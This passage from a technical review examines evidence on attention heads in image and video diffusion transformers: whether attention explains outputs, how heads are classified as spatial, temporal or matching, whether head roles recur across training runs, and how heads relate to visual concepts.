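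The last comparison is between head 7 and the other heads in its block, on new prompts and seeds. Suppose we generate 20 new clips with different animals and backgrounds, and note which of the block's 12 heads has the highest E in each. If the heads were interchangeable, head 7 would come first in about 1.7 clips on average, and in 5 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Coming first in 15 of the 20 clips would strongly support a consistent pattern, while coming first in only one would suggest that head 7 stood out in the original grid by chance.

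Head 10 needs a different measure, the effective number of cells its map covers. We can calculate this by rescaling the map to sum to one and taking the exponential of its entropy. A map spread evenly over a quarter of the 1,560 cells in a frame scores 390. But a head that does not respond to the word "cat" also has a flat map and a high score. So we should report the average size of the head's "cat" contribution alongside the description "more global", to distinguish a broad effect from no effect.

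### Whether attention explains anything

Passing all these tests shows only that a head's pattern is reliable. It doesn't show that the head's attention weights explain the model's output. Researchers in language processing had already argued about whether attention weights can do that.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mostly recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and then use attention to weigh the results before giving an answer. They first checked whether the most attended words were also the most influential, as measured by gradients or by deleting words one at a time. The rank correlation between attention and gradients, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on sports newsgroup posts. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was around 0.65 on both, which led them to suspect that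 the recurrent network mixes information between words before the attention step.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace also changed a model's attention weights and left everything else alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the answer. They also found very different weights that gave almost the same answer. In one negative review, the original weights focused on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. They argued that the weights shown in a heatmap can't be the reason for an answer if completely different weights would have produced it too.

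Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from substitute weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, don't come from any model that exists. And the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They proposed four tests:

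- They fixed all weights to be equal. On the two news datasets this barely hurt accuracy, so attention had little to explain there in the first place.
- They retrained the model from eight random seeds, to see how much attention varies without anyone tampering with it.
- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. For detecting diabetes in hospital notes, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) rose from 0.404 with equal weights to 0.753.
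- They trained whole models to give the same answers with different attention. This worked to a degree, but the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They were also worse guides for the simpler network on three of four datasets, with 0.503 on diabetes.

Whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Attention can offer an account that is plausible to a person but not faithful to how the model reached its answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends saliency methods to anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input words, since those methods are designed to provide them.

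These experiments don't transfer directly to image generators. The disputed models had one attention layer and gave a short answer, whereas Wan runs 360 cross-attention heads at every step and produces a video, so researchers have to choose what counts as "the same output". When Wu and Summa masked the top sink in each head of layer 12, the images changed, but a standard score for how well they match the prompt didn't measurably change over 553 prompts. In a harsher version of the test on 64 prompts, masking the top sink for all heads at once shifted the image by 0.347 on a scale of perceptual difference, against 0.053 for masking a random token. The most attended token therefore wasn't needed to match the prompt, though it had an important effect on which image the model produced.

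Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing applies fully here, because Wan's text encoder blends the words of the prompt before any head attends to them. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test is also useful. For head 7, it would mean replacing the map with a uniform one, keeping the values, and checking whether the cat's edge degrades more than when another head is changed in the same way.

The comparison with other heads is easy to skip, but skipping it can change the conclusion. On Z-Image, Li and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most concentrated attention, and four quality scores fell by 2.36 per cent on average. Removing 50 random heads lowered the scores by 1.84 per cent, and removing the 50 least concentrated heads lowered them by 1.60 per cent, so most of the drop came from losing 50 heads, whichever they were.

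## Which attention patterns recur across the heads of a trained model?

Most measurements of the shapes of attention maps come from engineers trying to speed up generation. *Sparse VideoGen* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention takes up over 80 per cent of the running time in the video model HunyuanVideo. If a head puts nearly all its weight on a few tokens, a program can skip the rest of its map. The engineers therefore sort heads by shape and measure how much the output changes when the program uses that sorting to decide what to skip.

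Nearly all of this work is about self-attention, whereas Cole and Grierson's grid shows cross-attention. A self-attention map is a square table with a row and a column for every token, so it takes more practice to read than a heatmap for one word.

The tokens of a video are ordered frame by frame. With L tokens per frame, position p in frame f is token number fL + p, and in the cat clip L is 1,560. If every token attends to its own frame, the map shows 1,560 × 1,560 blocks along the diagonal. If every token attends to the same position in other frames, the weights lie at multiples of 1,560 columns from the diagonal, which produces thin parallel stripes. A vertical line means all queries attend to the same key, as they do with an attention sink.

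### Local and global heads in image models

Zhang, Su and colleagues (*DiTFastAttnV2*, 2025) examined joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. In the image-to-image part of the attention map, many heads concentrated their weight near the diagonal, so each token attended mostly to its neighbours. Heads in the same layer differed a great deal. In the layer they show, head 10 attends almost everywhere, while heads 14 and 20 attend to neighbourhoods of different sizes. The local patterns stayed largely the same across prompts, but the three parts of the map that involve text had no such regularity and changed with the prompt.

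Heads also differed in how quickly they changed during denoising. Head 21's attention was much more similar from one step to the next than head 2's. DiTFastAttnV2 makes use of both differences by giving each head one of three treatments at each step:

- full attention
- arrow attention, which limits image tokens to nearby image tokens but keeps all attention to and from text
- caching, which reuses an output that the head computed at an earlier step

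To choose between them, the program runs eight calibration prompts and compares each head's normal output with its output under a treatment that needs less computation. The error is the squared difference relative to how much the normal output varies. An optimiser then looks for the fastest combination in which the errors of a layer's heads add up to no more than a threshold δ. No head's error may exceed 1.5 times an equal share of δ. In a layer of 24 heads with δ = 0.2, the cap per head is 1.5 × 0.2 / 24 = 0.0125.

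On Stable Diffusion 3 at 1024 × 1024 pixels, the method removed 41 per cent of the attention computation at δ = 0.2 and 69 per cent at δ = 1. An automatic score of human preference barely changed, from 0.2926 originally to 0.2933 at δ = 0.2 and 0.2923 at δ = 1. The pictures themselves did change, and their perceptual distance from the originals was 0.18 at δ = 0.2 and 0.32 at δ = 1. On FLUX at 2048 × 2048 pixels, the method removed up to 68 per cent of the attention computation and made generation up to 1.5 times faster.

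These percentages don't measure how many heads are local, because much of the saving comes from caching. In a test on Stable Diffusion 3 with the threshold held at 0.4, arrow attention alone removed 30 per cent of the computation, and adding caching raised the saving to 55 per cent.

The better evidence that heads differ comes from comparing DiTFastAttnV2, which chooses settings for each head, with the older DiTFastAttn, which treats all heads in a layer alike. When DiTFastAttn also used arrow attention, it removed 44 per cent at a perceptual distance of 0.297, while DiTFastAttnV2 removed 55 per cent at 0.238. The two methods also search for their settings differently, so we can't credit the whole improvement to choosing per head.

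### Spatial and temporal heads in video models

Xi and colleagues divide the self-attention heads of video models into spatial heads, which attend mainly within a frame and its neighbours, and temporal heads, which attend to the same position across frames. To classify a head, their program computes the head's output with full attention, with a mask that keeps the spatial pattern, and with a mask that keeps the temporal pattern. It labels the head by the mask whose output has the smaller mean squared error relative to full attention. Both masks also keep the text tokens and the first frame, which both kinds of head weight heavily. Running the test on every query would save no time, so the program samples 1 per cent of the queries, which adds about 3 per cent to the running time.

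Xi and colleagues also forced all heads to use the same mask. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, between each accelerated video and the one made with full attention. A higher ratio means a closer match.

| Model and task | Spatial mask for all heads | Temporal mask for all heads | Mask chosen per head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CogVideoX-v1.5, image to video | 24.6 | 23.8 | 28.2 |
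| CogVideoX-v1.5, text to video | 23.2 | 23.8 | 30.0 |
| HunyuanVideo, text to video | 21.4 | 25.9 | 29.5 |

All three settings needed a similar amount of computation. For text to video on CogVideoX, choosing the mask separately for each head gained 6.2 decibels over the better single mask, cutting squared pixel error to about a quarter. This is good evidence that heads need different tokens. The wrong mask mostly changed the video rather than making it uglier. The image-quality score was 62.2 per cent with the spatial mask everywhere, 63.0 per cent with the per-head choice and 62.4 per cent with full attention.

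The test can't show that there are exactly two kinds of head, because it labels even a head that fits neither mask well. *Sparse-vDiT* (2025) uses four patterns for the same kind of model: full, diagonal, multi-diagonal and vertical stripes. *Mixture of Distributions Matters* (2026) describes three basic shapes: blocks on the diagonal, stripes parallel to it and vertical lines. It also reports that maps in the middle and late steps blend all three. If so, any single label for those maps is an approximation.

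### Whether a head keeps its pattern

Researchers disagree about how stable these types are. Xi and colleagues write that a head can be spatial for one prompt and temporal for another, so their program classifies heads during generation. *Sparse-vDiT* calls the patterns "relatively fixed and input-invariant" and assigns them in advance from a small number of samples. *ScalingAttention* (2026) similarly attributes them to a static structure in the model's weights. *DFSAttn* (2026) argues for a dynamic method because patterns vary between layers and heads, but each head could still have its own fixed label unless its pattern also changed.

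Part of the disagreement may come from forcing a choice between two masks. Suppose the spatial and temporal masks give a head errors of 0.010 and 0.011 on one prompt, and 0.011 and 0.010 on the next. The head's label changes from spatial to temporal, although its attention has hardly changed. A head with errors of 0.002 and 0.050 would almost never change label. Publishing both errors for every head over many prompts would show how common each case is.

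An attention map can also keep its general shape while its details change. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers*, found the same diagonal and parallel stripes across prompts and across several video models. They then reused the self-attention maps from one video while Wan2.1's 1.3-billion-parameter model generated another. When the maps came from a video of a driving car and the prompt described a running dog, the result resembled the car video and did not follow the prompt. With the same maps and a prompt for a red car, the result was nearly identical to the original video except for the colour.

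The differences between two striped maps that look alike can therefore contain the layout of a whole scene. Wen and colleagues transferred the maps of whole layers, so we can't tell from their experiment which heads were responsible for the layout.

### Maps that look alike but tolerate different changes

Wen and colleagues also tested whether they could remove the smallest weights from heads that look sparse. In the video model Mochi, removing the smallest 10 per cent of each head's weights visibly damaged the video. Masking one layer at a time showed that layers 44 and 45 were unusually sensitive. When the researchers left those two layers intact, they could remove 70 per cent of the weights in all other layers and still get reasonably good videos. Yet they found nothing in the maps of layers 44 and 45 that distinguished them from the maps of other layers.

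Mochi's sink heads were easier to recognise. Wen and colleagues counted a head as a sink head if more than half of its tokens attended heavily to one position. They found sink heads only in the last four layers, and more than 80 per cent of the heads in layers 46 and 47 were consistently sink heads. The same heads were sink heads across 14 prompts, but the position they attended to moved unpredictably around the frame.

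The sink tokens had short value vectors, which suggests that these heads add little. To test this, Wen and colleagues zeroed the output of every sink head, about 4 per cent of the model's heads. This preserved video quality, whereas zeroing the same number of other heads chosen at random made it worse. They illustrate this with one prompt, a time-lapse of a flower, so we don't know how large the difference is in general. They found no sinks in Wan, and retraining Mochi's last four layers from scratch removed its sinks.

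### What a successful mask shows about function

Masking tests are more informative than heatmaps because they compare a head's outputs, not only its weights. If the spatial mask barely changes a head's output, distant frames had little effect on it.

We still can't tell from this what the head contributes to the video. Xi and colleagues associate temporal heads with consistency over time, which is plausible, but a head that reads the same position in every frame could be passing on colour, texture or the identity of an object. We could test their interpretation by disabling the temporal heads and checking whether consistency drops more than other qualities do, and more than it drops when we disable the same number of spatial heads.

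A mask can also succeed without matching the head's attention pattern, because the weights make little difference when the values are alike. In a clear sky, near and distant patches may have very similar values, so a head that attends to the entire sky would be labelled local. The label identifies tokens that are enough to reproduce the output, not necessarily the ones the head attends to.

### Heads that match points between frames

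In *Denoise to Track*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied self-attention heads in several video models, including the one Cole and Grierson used. They describe matching heads, which link a patch to the corresponding patches in other frames; semantic heads, which link patches with similar content; and position heads, which link neighbouring patches. They report that these roles stay the same across videos. They identified the three types by looking at maps, but they also measured a difference that doesn't depend on a viewer's judgement.

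The measurement uses the way these models represent position. Rotary position embedding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query and a key are Δ positions apart, a pair with frequency ω adds this to their score:

|q| |k| cos(θ + ωΔ)

Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two pairs and θ is the angle between them before rotation. With θ = 0, moving three positions away lowers the cosine from 1 to −0.99 if ω = 1, but only to 0.9996 if ω = 0.01. High-frequency pairs therefore make a head sensitive to exact distance, while low-frequency pairs let it match similar content over longer distances.

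Yuan and colleagues compared a matching head, L18H5, with a position head, L20H8. The matching head's queries and keys were longest in the low frequencies, and the position head's were longest in the high frequencies. This fits the names well, but it covers only two heads, which the researchers had already labelled.

They then used single heads to track points through real videos. Their system adds a little noise to a video, runs one denoising step and records the key vectors of one head. It compares the key at the starting point with the keys in later frames and takes the best matches as the point's new positions. To choose the head, they scored every head by average Jaccard on TAP-Vid DAVIS, a benchmark of real videos with labelled points. Average Jaccard combines accuracy in locating points with accuracy in detecting when they are hidden. In almost every layer, the best head tracked points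 better than the features of the whole layer.

In the full system, head selection raised the score from 40.97 to 48.61, but the higher score is for Cosmos-Predict2-2B, a different model that works at a higher resolution. Wan2.1 scored 41.27 with selection, so the 7.6-point gain doesn't describe Wan's heads. The researchers also picked the head using the same benchmark they used to measure the gain, which biases the result in favour of selection.

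They used the same head on two other datasets. On one, TAP-Vid Kinetics, the Wan version scored 47.7 per cent for locating points, against 37.4 per cent for an earlier tracker, DiffTrack, using the same model. The two trackers differ in several other ways, so this doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing one head. These tests show that some heads contain good information about matching points. Because none of the tests changes a head while the model generates a video, they don't show that the model depends on those heads to keep objects consistent.

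### Parts of an object in text attention

*Seg4Diff* (2025) is closer to the cat grid because it concerns the image-to-text part of joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3, which is equivalent to cross-attention. Averaging the heads of layer 9 gives maps that segment objects in photographs with a mean intersection over union of 89.2 per cent on the 20 PascalVOC classes. Individual heads in that layer attend to different parts of an object. For the word "bear", some highlight the ears and others the legs, and only the average covers the whole animal.

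The evidence for this division into parts is visual. The researchers scored every head separately on PascalVOC, but the score measures overlap with the whole object, so a head that reliably highlighted ears would score badly, much like a head with a noisy map. Measuring the division would require images with labelled parts and a check that the same head highlights the ears of different animals. When the researchers blurred image-to-text attention one layer at a time, blurring layer 9 led to images unrelated to the prompt, while blurring other layers did much less damage. This supports a special role for layer 9 as a whole, but it isn't evidence that any individual head in the layer has one.

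Word maps may be less useful for some models. Wen and colleagues found that Mochi and HunyuanVideo concentrate their text attention on the start token, which comes before the first word of the prompt. When the researchers kept only that token's features, Mochi generated very similar videos. In such a model, the map for "cat" could miss most of how the prompt affects the video.

### Names based on entropy

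Roy (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models*, claims to identify eight kinds of head, including "semantic integration" with an entropy of 2.68 and "global structure" with 5.37. The model is a U-Net rather than a DiT, with 262 million parameters and a few self-attention layers. Roy trained it on 64 × 64 images of faces, some synthetic and some from the CelebA dataset. It has no text input, so it has no cross-attention.

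For one query with weights Aⱼ, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ Aⱼ log₂ Aⱼ

This converts into an effective number of positions, 2ᴴ, as with the measure suggested for head 10. The "semantic" head effectively covers about 6 positions and the "global" head about 41. Even this comparison depends on the grid size. Roy's model has attention on 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids, and 41 positions are 65 per cent of the smaller grid but 16 per cent of the larger.

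Entropy also doesn't depend on where the weights are. A head that divides its weight equally among eight positions has an entropy of 3 bits, whether those positions lie along a jawline or are chosen at random from the background. Entropy could support describing a head as "local" or "more global", but not describing its function as "edge detection" or "semantic integration".

The reported numbers add to the doubt. The results table gives an entropy of 3.18 ± 0.12 for edge detection and 3.09 ± 0.18 for texture analysis, so the two ranges overlap, but the abstract gives 4.16 for texture analysis. The table lists only three of the eight heads, and its specialisation scores don't fit the paper's formula. The edge head's score of 0.238 implies a maximum entropy of about 4.2 bits, but the maximum is 6 bits on the smaller grid and 8 on the larger. Roy also tested the model by removing layers, but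 only in groups, and acknowledges that testing the roles of heads would require removing heads individually.

### No measured outline head

None of these studies measures a head that follows an object's outline. Roy names an edge-detection head, but entropy can't show that it detects edges. The part maps in *Seg4Diff* are the closest match in type of attention, but they show regions of an object, not its boundary. The spatial, temporal and matching heads of video models are all self-attention heads, so they neither support nor contradict what Cole and Grierson saw in head 7.

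The methods used for compression would probably miss a head that traces outlines, because they compare attention maps with fixed shapes such as diagonals and stripes, and an outline is in a different place in every image. Zhang, Su and colleagues found no consistent pattern across prompts in the text parts of joint attention, and a head that traced outlines perfectly would look just as irregular there. To find one, a researcher would need a measure such as the edge score E.

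## Do the same heads take the same roles when a model is trained again?

Everyone who downloads Wan2.1 gets the same learned weights, so head 7 of block 15 is the same in every copy. If Wan-AI trained the model again from different random starting weights, the head in that position might do something else.

The numbering of attention heads is arbitrary, as Li and Shen (2026) confirm in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, so the architecture gives no reason to expect a role to fall to the same head number when a model is trained again. A layer with 12 heads has 12! = 479,001,600 orderings that all compute the same function. If the starting weights of every head come from the same random distribution and training treats the heads alike, all these orderings are equally likely. If every new run produced exactly one outline head in block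 15, it would be head 7 in one run out of 12 on average.

This argument doesn't apply to blocks. The first block works on tokens that no other block has changed, and the last block's result goes straight to the output, so swapping the two would change what the model computes. A role could therefore appear in the same block in every training run, but in different heads of that block.

### Nine training runs of Open-Sora

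Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, trained the video model Open-Sora from scratch nine times, with three random seeds at each of three sizes (306 million, 760 million and 1.03 billion parameters). Open-Sora has separate layers for spatial and temporal attention, so a temporal head can only compare frames at the same spatial position.

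The training clips came from UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, and had 16 frames of 256 × 256 pixels. At every position, each temporal head therefore has a 16 × 16 map showing how much each frame takes from every other frame. Ha and colleagues saved each model many times during training and recorded the maps of all its temporal heads at each checkpoint.

They summarised each map with a score called cross-frame attention concentration. For one row of weights p over N = 16 frames, the score is

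C = 1 − H(p) / log N

Here H is the same entropy that Roy used. A uniform row has an entropy of log 16 and a score of 0. If a row splits its weight equally between two frames, its entropy is log 2, which is a quarter of log 16, so its score is 0.75. A row with all its weight on one frame scores 1. A head's score is the average over all its rows, positions and clips.

Like entropy, the score doesn't depend on which frames get the weight, so a head that attends to its own frame can score the same as one that attends to a frame ten steps away. The score also rises if the query and key vectors grow longer, because larger differences between the attention logits in a row make the softmax sharper without changing which frame gets the most weight.

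### Which heads the rule selects

Ha and colleagues selected heads that met two conditions. First, a line with one bend had to fit the head's scores over training better than a straight line did. They tested the improvement in fit against 20,000 simulated trajectories without a bend and corrected for the number of heads. Second, the head's score had to rise by more than 0.1 between the first and last checkpoints.

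The table shows the result for the four primary runs.

| Model | Run | Temporal heads | Passed the bend test | Selected | Share selected | Selected in the first block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 760M | A | 448 | 232 | 16 | 3.6% | 8 of 16 |
| 760M | B | 448 | 226 | 23 | 5.1% | 8 of 16 |
| 1.03B | A | 588 | 369 | 75 | 12.8% | 10 of 21 |
| 1.03B | B | 588 | 496 | 26 | 4.4% | 12 of 21 |

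More than half the heads in every run passed the bend test, though Ha and colleagues warn that the test probably passes too many. The selected group is small mainly because of the 0.1 threshold. A threshold of 0.05 selects 23, 40, 136 and 68 heads in the same four runs, or 5 to 23 per cent.

The count also depends on when the comparison ends. The rule selected 23 heads in 760M Run B over the full run, but 81 when Ha and colleagues ended the comparison at step 38,000 to match the checkpoints of a third run. So the evidence supports the claim that a minority of heads become much more concentrated, but not any particular percentage.

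Ha and colleagues settled on the rule after seeing the 760M results, so those results can't confirm it. They recorded the rule on 8 July 2026, before examining any 1.03B model, and then applied it unchanged to the 1.03B runs, the 306M runs and the third 760M run. The three 306M runs had 17, 10 and 21 selected heads out of 256.

An average over all heads would have hidden these changes. In 760M Run A, the mean score over all heads fell from 0.252 to 0.110, while the mean of the 16 selected heads rose from 0.258 to 0.488. A score of 0.25 corresponds to an even spread over 8 frames, 0.110 to about 12 frames and 0.488 to about 4. Most heads spread their attention more widely during training, and a few narrowed it. Because only 16 of the 448 heads were selected, their rise of 0.23 lifted the overall mean by only 16 × 0.23 / 448 = 0.008.

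The rule selects heads whose scores rise, so the rise in the selected heads isn't surprising. It also misses any head that reaches its final pattern by step 1,000, the first checkpoint that counts, however clear the pattern is. In the first block of a 760M model, the highest score rose from about 0.013 before training to 0.424 at that step.

### The same block, but different heads

At first sight, the selected heads seem to recur in the same positions when a model is retrained. The two primary 760M runs have five selected heads with the same block and head number, compared with an average of 16 × 23 / 448 = 0.8 expected from random choice (P = 0.0007). The two 1.03B runs share nine, compared with 3.3 expected (P = 0.003).

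But all five shared heads in the 760M model are in the first block, where each run selected 8 of the 16 heads. Two random choices of 8 heads from 16 share 4 on average, and they share 5 or more 31 per cent of the time. In the first block of the 1.03B model, the runs selected 10 and 12 of the 21 heads and shared 6, while random choices of those sizes would share 5.7 on average. The overlap therefore shows that both runs tend to select heads from the first block, but not that they tend to select the same heads within it.

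Ha and colleagues found the same thing when they ranked all heads by how much their scores rose, after adjusting for the scores at step 1,000. The top heads matched more often than expected by chance in all nine comparisons between pairs of runs of the same size (P < 0.001). When the researchers left out the first block, none of the comparisons reached that threshold. The lowest P value was 0.02, for one 1.03B pair, so some weaker regularity in later blocks is still possible.

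We would expect the chance-level overlap inside the first block if heads are interchangeable. The preference for the first block is more informative, because interchangeability gives no reason to expect it. Ha and colleagues don't explain this preference, but they suggest experiments that change the optimisation or the placement of blocks.

### Patterns that return under other numbers

The same attention patterns appear when a model is trained again, but not in the same numbered heads. Ha and colleagues examined the final maps of 34 selected heads from the two 760M runs. The strongest feature was attention to the same frame in 20 heads and attention to the frame just before or after in 13. Both of these patterns appeared in both runs. The remaining head was still diffuse, and none of the 34 was an attention sink for a single frame.

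One of them, L1H9 in Run A (head 9 of the second block, since both numbers start at zero), began with 0.062 of its attention weight on the same frame, the same as in a uniform map. By step 95,000 this had risen to 0.764. A head like this takes most of its content from the frame it is writing to, so it passes relatively little between frames even though it is in a temporal layer.

A head's number is a poor guide to its role when the model is trained again. In Run A, head L0H15 put 0.548 of its weight on the next frame and 0.107 on the previous one, but in Run B it put 0.080 on the next frame and 0.428 on the previous one. Calling it the head that looks ahead, based only on Run A, would be wrong for Run B.

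"Head 7" therefore refers to a place in one set of weights, not a role that the architecture assigns. Cole and Grierson's description can be true of the released 1.3-billion-parameter model, where anyone can check it, but it is no reason to look at head 7 in the larger Wan2.1 model, which has its own weights. A fine-tuned copy of the smaller model starts with the same head 7, although further training could change it.

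A claim that could carry over to a new model would describe the kind of head and perhaps where in the network it tends to appear. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) found heads for spatial relations in small image DiTs of several sizes, but the head numbers differed between models with different text encoders.

### Matching heads by their maps

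To compare two training runs, a researcher has to decide which head in one corresponds to which head in the other. Comparing the heads' raw weights doesn't work well. Li and Shen point out that multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and its key matrix by the inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged. Position embeddings can limit which matrices work, but two heads with identical attention maps may still have very different weights.

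Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared the maps instead. They trained each design of small language model (2 to 8 layers) 50 times and each design of a 12-layer model 5 times. Using a fixed set of prompts, they matched each head in one run to the head with the most similar maps in the same layer of another run. A head's stability is its average similarity to these matches across runs, where 1 means identical maps.

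In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Most of the larger designs also showed a dip around the middle layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads within a layer were most alike in the early and late layers, which makes a close match easier to find there and explains part of the contrast.

Block 15 is in the middle of Wan's 30 blocks, so if Wan followed the same trend, that block's heads would be among the hardest to find again after retraining. This is only a guess, because the evidence comes from self-attention in much smaller language models.

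Adding weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large, also made heads in the deeper models more stable and barely affected how well those models predicted text. Ha and colleagues trained Open-Sora without weight decay, so adding it might produce heads that are easier to match across runs. Weight decay still couldn't tie a role to a head number, because it treats all heads alike.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable across training runs than the heads that write to it. This makes sense because the heads can divide the work differently and their outputs can still add up to a similar total.

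Simple kinds of head recur across training runs in language models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a small model trained with several seeds. Every run had at least one head that attended to the previous token and at least one induction head, which attends to what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

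The layer where a head takes on a role can vary between runs, however. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia language models. Previous-token heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps across seeds and sizes, but in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The timing was much less regular for Open-Sora's selected heads, whose scores in the 760M runs started to rise anywhere from about 2,000 to more than 60,000 steps into training.

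The Open-Sora comparison covers only temporal attention, in one model family, with one dataset and three seeds per size. Wan has no separate temporal heads because its self-attention covers all positions in all frames. Ha and colleagues suggest summing such a head's weights over the positions in each frame to get a frame-by-frame map, which they could score in the same way. This wouldn't help with Cole and Grierson's grid, because the keys in cross-attention are words, not frames.

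### Removing ten of the selected heads

Ha and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads help keep a video consistent from frame to frame. Before generating any clips, they chose ten heads from 760M Run A whose scores had clearly risen, and ten unselected heads at random for comparison. They then generated clips for 32 prompts with the full model, with the selected heads zeroed and with the random heads zeroed, using the same starting noise each time.

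They measured consistency by warp error. In the standard definition, from *Learning Blind Video Temporal Consistency* (2018), a program estimates how each pixel moves between two frames and uses this to shift the second frame back onto the first. The error between frames t and t + 1 is

E = Σ Mᵢ ‖Vₜ(i) − V̂ₜ₊₁(i)‖² / Σ Mᵢ

Here Vₜ(i) is pixel i of the first frame, V̂ₜ₊₁(i) is the same pixel of the shifted second frame, and Mᵢ is 1 where the pixel is visible in both frames and 0 elsewhere. The score for a clip is the average over all pairs of neighbouring frames. Flicker and objects that change shape should raise it.

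| Condition | Warp error | Motion, pixels per frame | Perceptual change between frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.0285 | 3.55 | 0.140 |
| Ten selected heads zeroed | 0.0257 | 2.65 | 0.119 |
| Ten random heads zeroed | 0.0254 | 3.23 | 0.127 |

Ha and colleagues predicted that zeroing the selected heads would raise warp error compared with both the full model and a model with random heads zeroed. Neither test supported this (P = 0.983 and P = 0.939). Both tests were one-sided, so P values near 1 mean only that there was no sign of an increase.

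This doesn't show that the heads are unimportant, because warp error depends heavily on how much the video moves. A clip that repeats the same frame 16 times has a warp error of zero. Within each condition, the rank correlation between motion and warp error was about 0.91. Zeroing the selected heads reduced motion by 25 per cent, which by itself would lower warp error. This could have hidden a loss of consistency in the video's objects, or there may have been no loss. The perceptual measure has the same problem, since frames differ less when there is less motion.

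The drop in motion doesn't show that the selected heads have a special role either. Zeroing random heads reduced motion by 9 per cent, and the difference between zeroing selected and random heads was not significant (P = 0.062). Ha and colleagues only made this comparison after seeing the warp-error results. The experiment used 32 clips, which may have been too few to detect a small effect. Other heads could also have hidden an effect by making up for the zeroed ones.

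A metric that accounts for motion could help. *StreamingT2V* (2024) proposes a motion-aware warp error that is low only when a video is consistent and moves a lot, so a frozen clip would not score well. But the error could rise after an ablation just because the video moved less, so a researcher testing whether these heads support consistency would still need to report motion and consistency separately.

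## Do particular heads correspond to visual concepts such as colour, style or lighting?

A head can be associated with a visual concept even if its attention map has no repeatable shape. *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) scored all 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 34 concepts, including colour, image style and lighting. That model is a U-Net, not a diffusion transformer, and has 16 cross-attention layers with 8 heads each.

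### Scoring heads against a list of concepts

The researchers used GPT-4o, a language model, to list common visual concepts and ten words for each. The words for material include "wood" and "glass", and those for lighting include "backlit" and "twilight". They then generated 2,100 images from varied prompts. At each of the 50 denoising steps, their program scored every head as follows:

1. Pick one word at random for each of the 34 concepts.
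2. Run each word through the text encoder on its own, and use the head's projection to turn it into a key.
3. Compare these keys with the head's queries for the current image, using a softmax over the words at each position.
4. Average each word's weight over the whole image.
5. Give one point to the concept with the highest average.

The 34 words are only probes, so they don't affect the image and don't need to appear in the prompt. Colour gets a point if the head's queries match a colour word better than the words for the other 33 concepts. The score doesn't use the head's values or its slice of the output matrix.

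Each head assigns 2,100 × 50 = 105,000 points in total. A concept's head relevance vector (HRV) lists the points the concept received from each of the 128 heads, rescaled to add up to 128. A value of 3 means that the concept received three times as many points from that head as from the average head.

Park and colleagues award points instead of adding up the weights because the heads work on different scales. Before the softmax, the scores in head 4 of layer 15 were about eight times as large as those in head 1 of layer 16, so a sum would mostly reflect the heads with large scores. But points don't show how much more weight the top word received than the others. The top word earns one point whether a head gives it 60 per cent of the weight or 3.1 per cent, which is barely more than an equal share of 2.9 per cent.

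The researchers also computed a separate vector for each concept at each step. In a two-dimensional plot of these 1,700 vectors, those for the same concept lie close together regardless of step, which suggests that the associations last throughout denoising. The researchers also averaged the vectors over all concepts, and the result hardly changed between steps. This is much weaker evidence, because each head's points add up to the same total at every step. Without the rescaling, the averages would be identical across steps even if the associations changed completely.

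### Weakening the most relevant heads first

A high score shows only that a head's queries match certain words. Park and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring heads affect the image by weakening heads one after another, first from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order. To weaken a head, they multiplied its weights on the prompt's words by −2 at every step. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to measure how much of the concept remained.

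In an image of a copper object, weakening the 11 heads most relevant to material removed the look of copper. Starting with the least relevant heads, it took 71 to remove it. "Copper" wasn't one of the ten words used to score the heads for material, so the association extends beyond those words. In Stable Diffusion XL, a larger U-Net with 1,300 cross-attention heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads were weakened when the most relevant went first, and after 711 when the least relevant did.

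They also compared the HRV order with three random orders. The table gives the area between the two CLIP curves. A larger area means the order is better at putting the heads that matter first.

| Concept | HRV order | Random orders, average | Best random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric patterns | 14.75 | 0.27 | 4.29 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | 1.96 | 8.38 |
| Image style | 9.46 | −0.50 | 2.20 |
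| Animals | 8.13 | 0.10 | 3.02 |
| Colour | 7.33 | 0.04 | 5.33 |
| Material | 6.63 | 1.86 | 5.85 |

The HRV order beat every random order for all six concepts, so the scores contain information about what the heads affect. The evidence is stronger for style than for colour. For material, one of only three random orders came close to the HRV order, so the copper example is weak evidence on its own.

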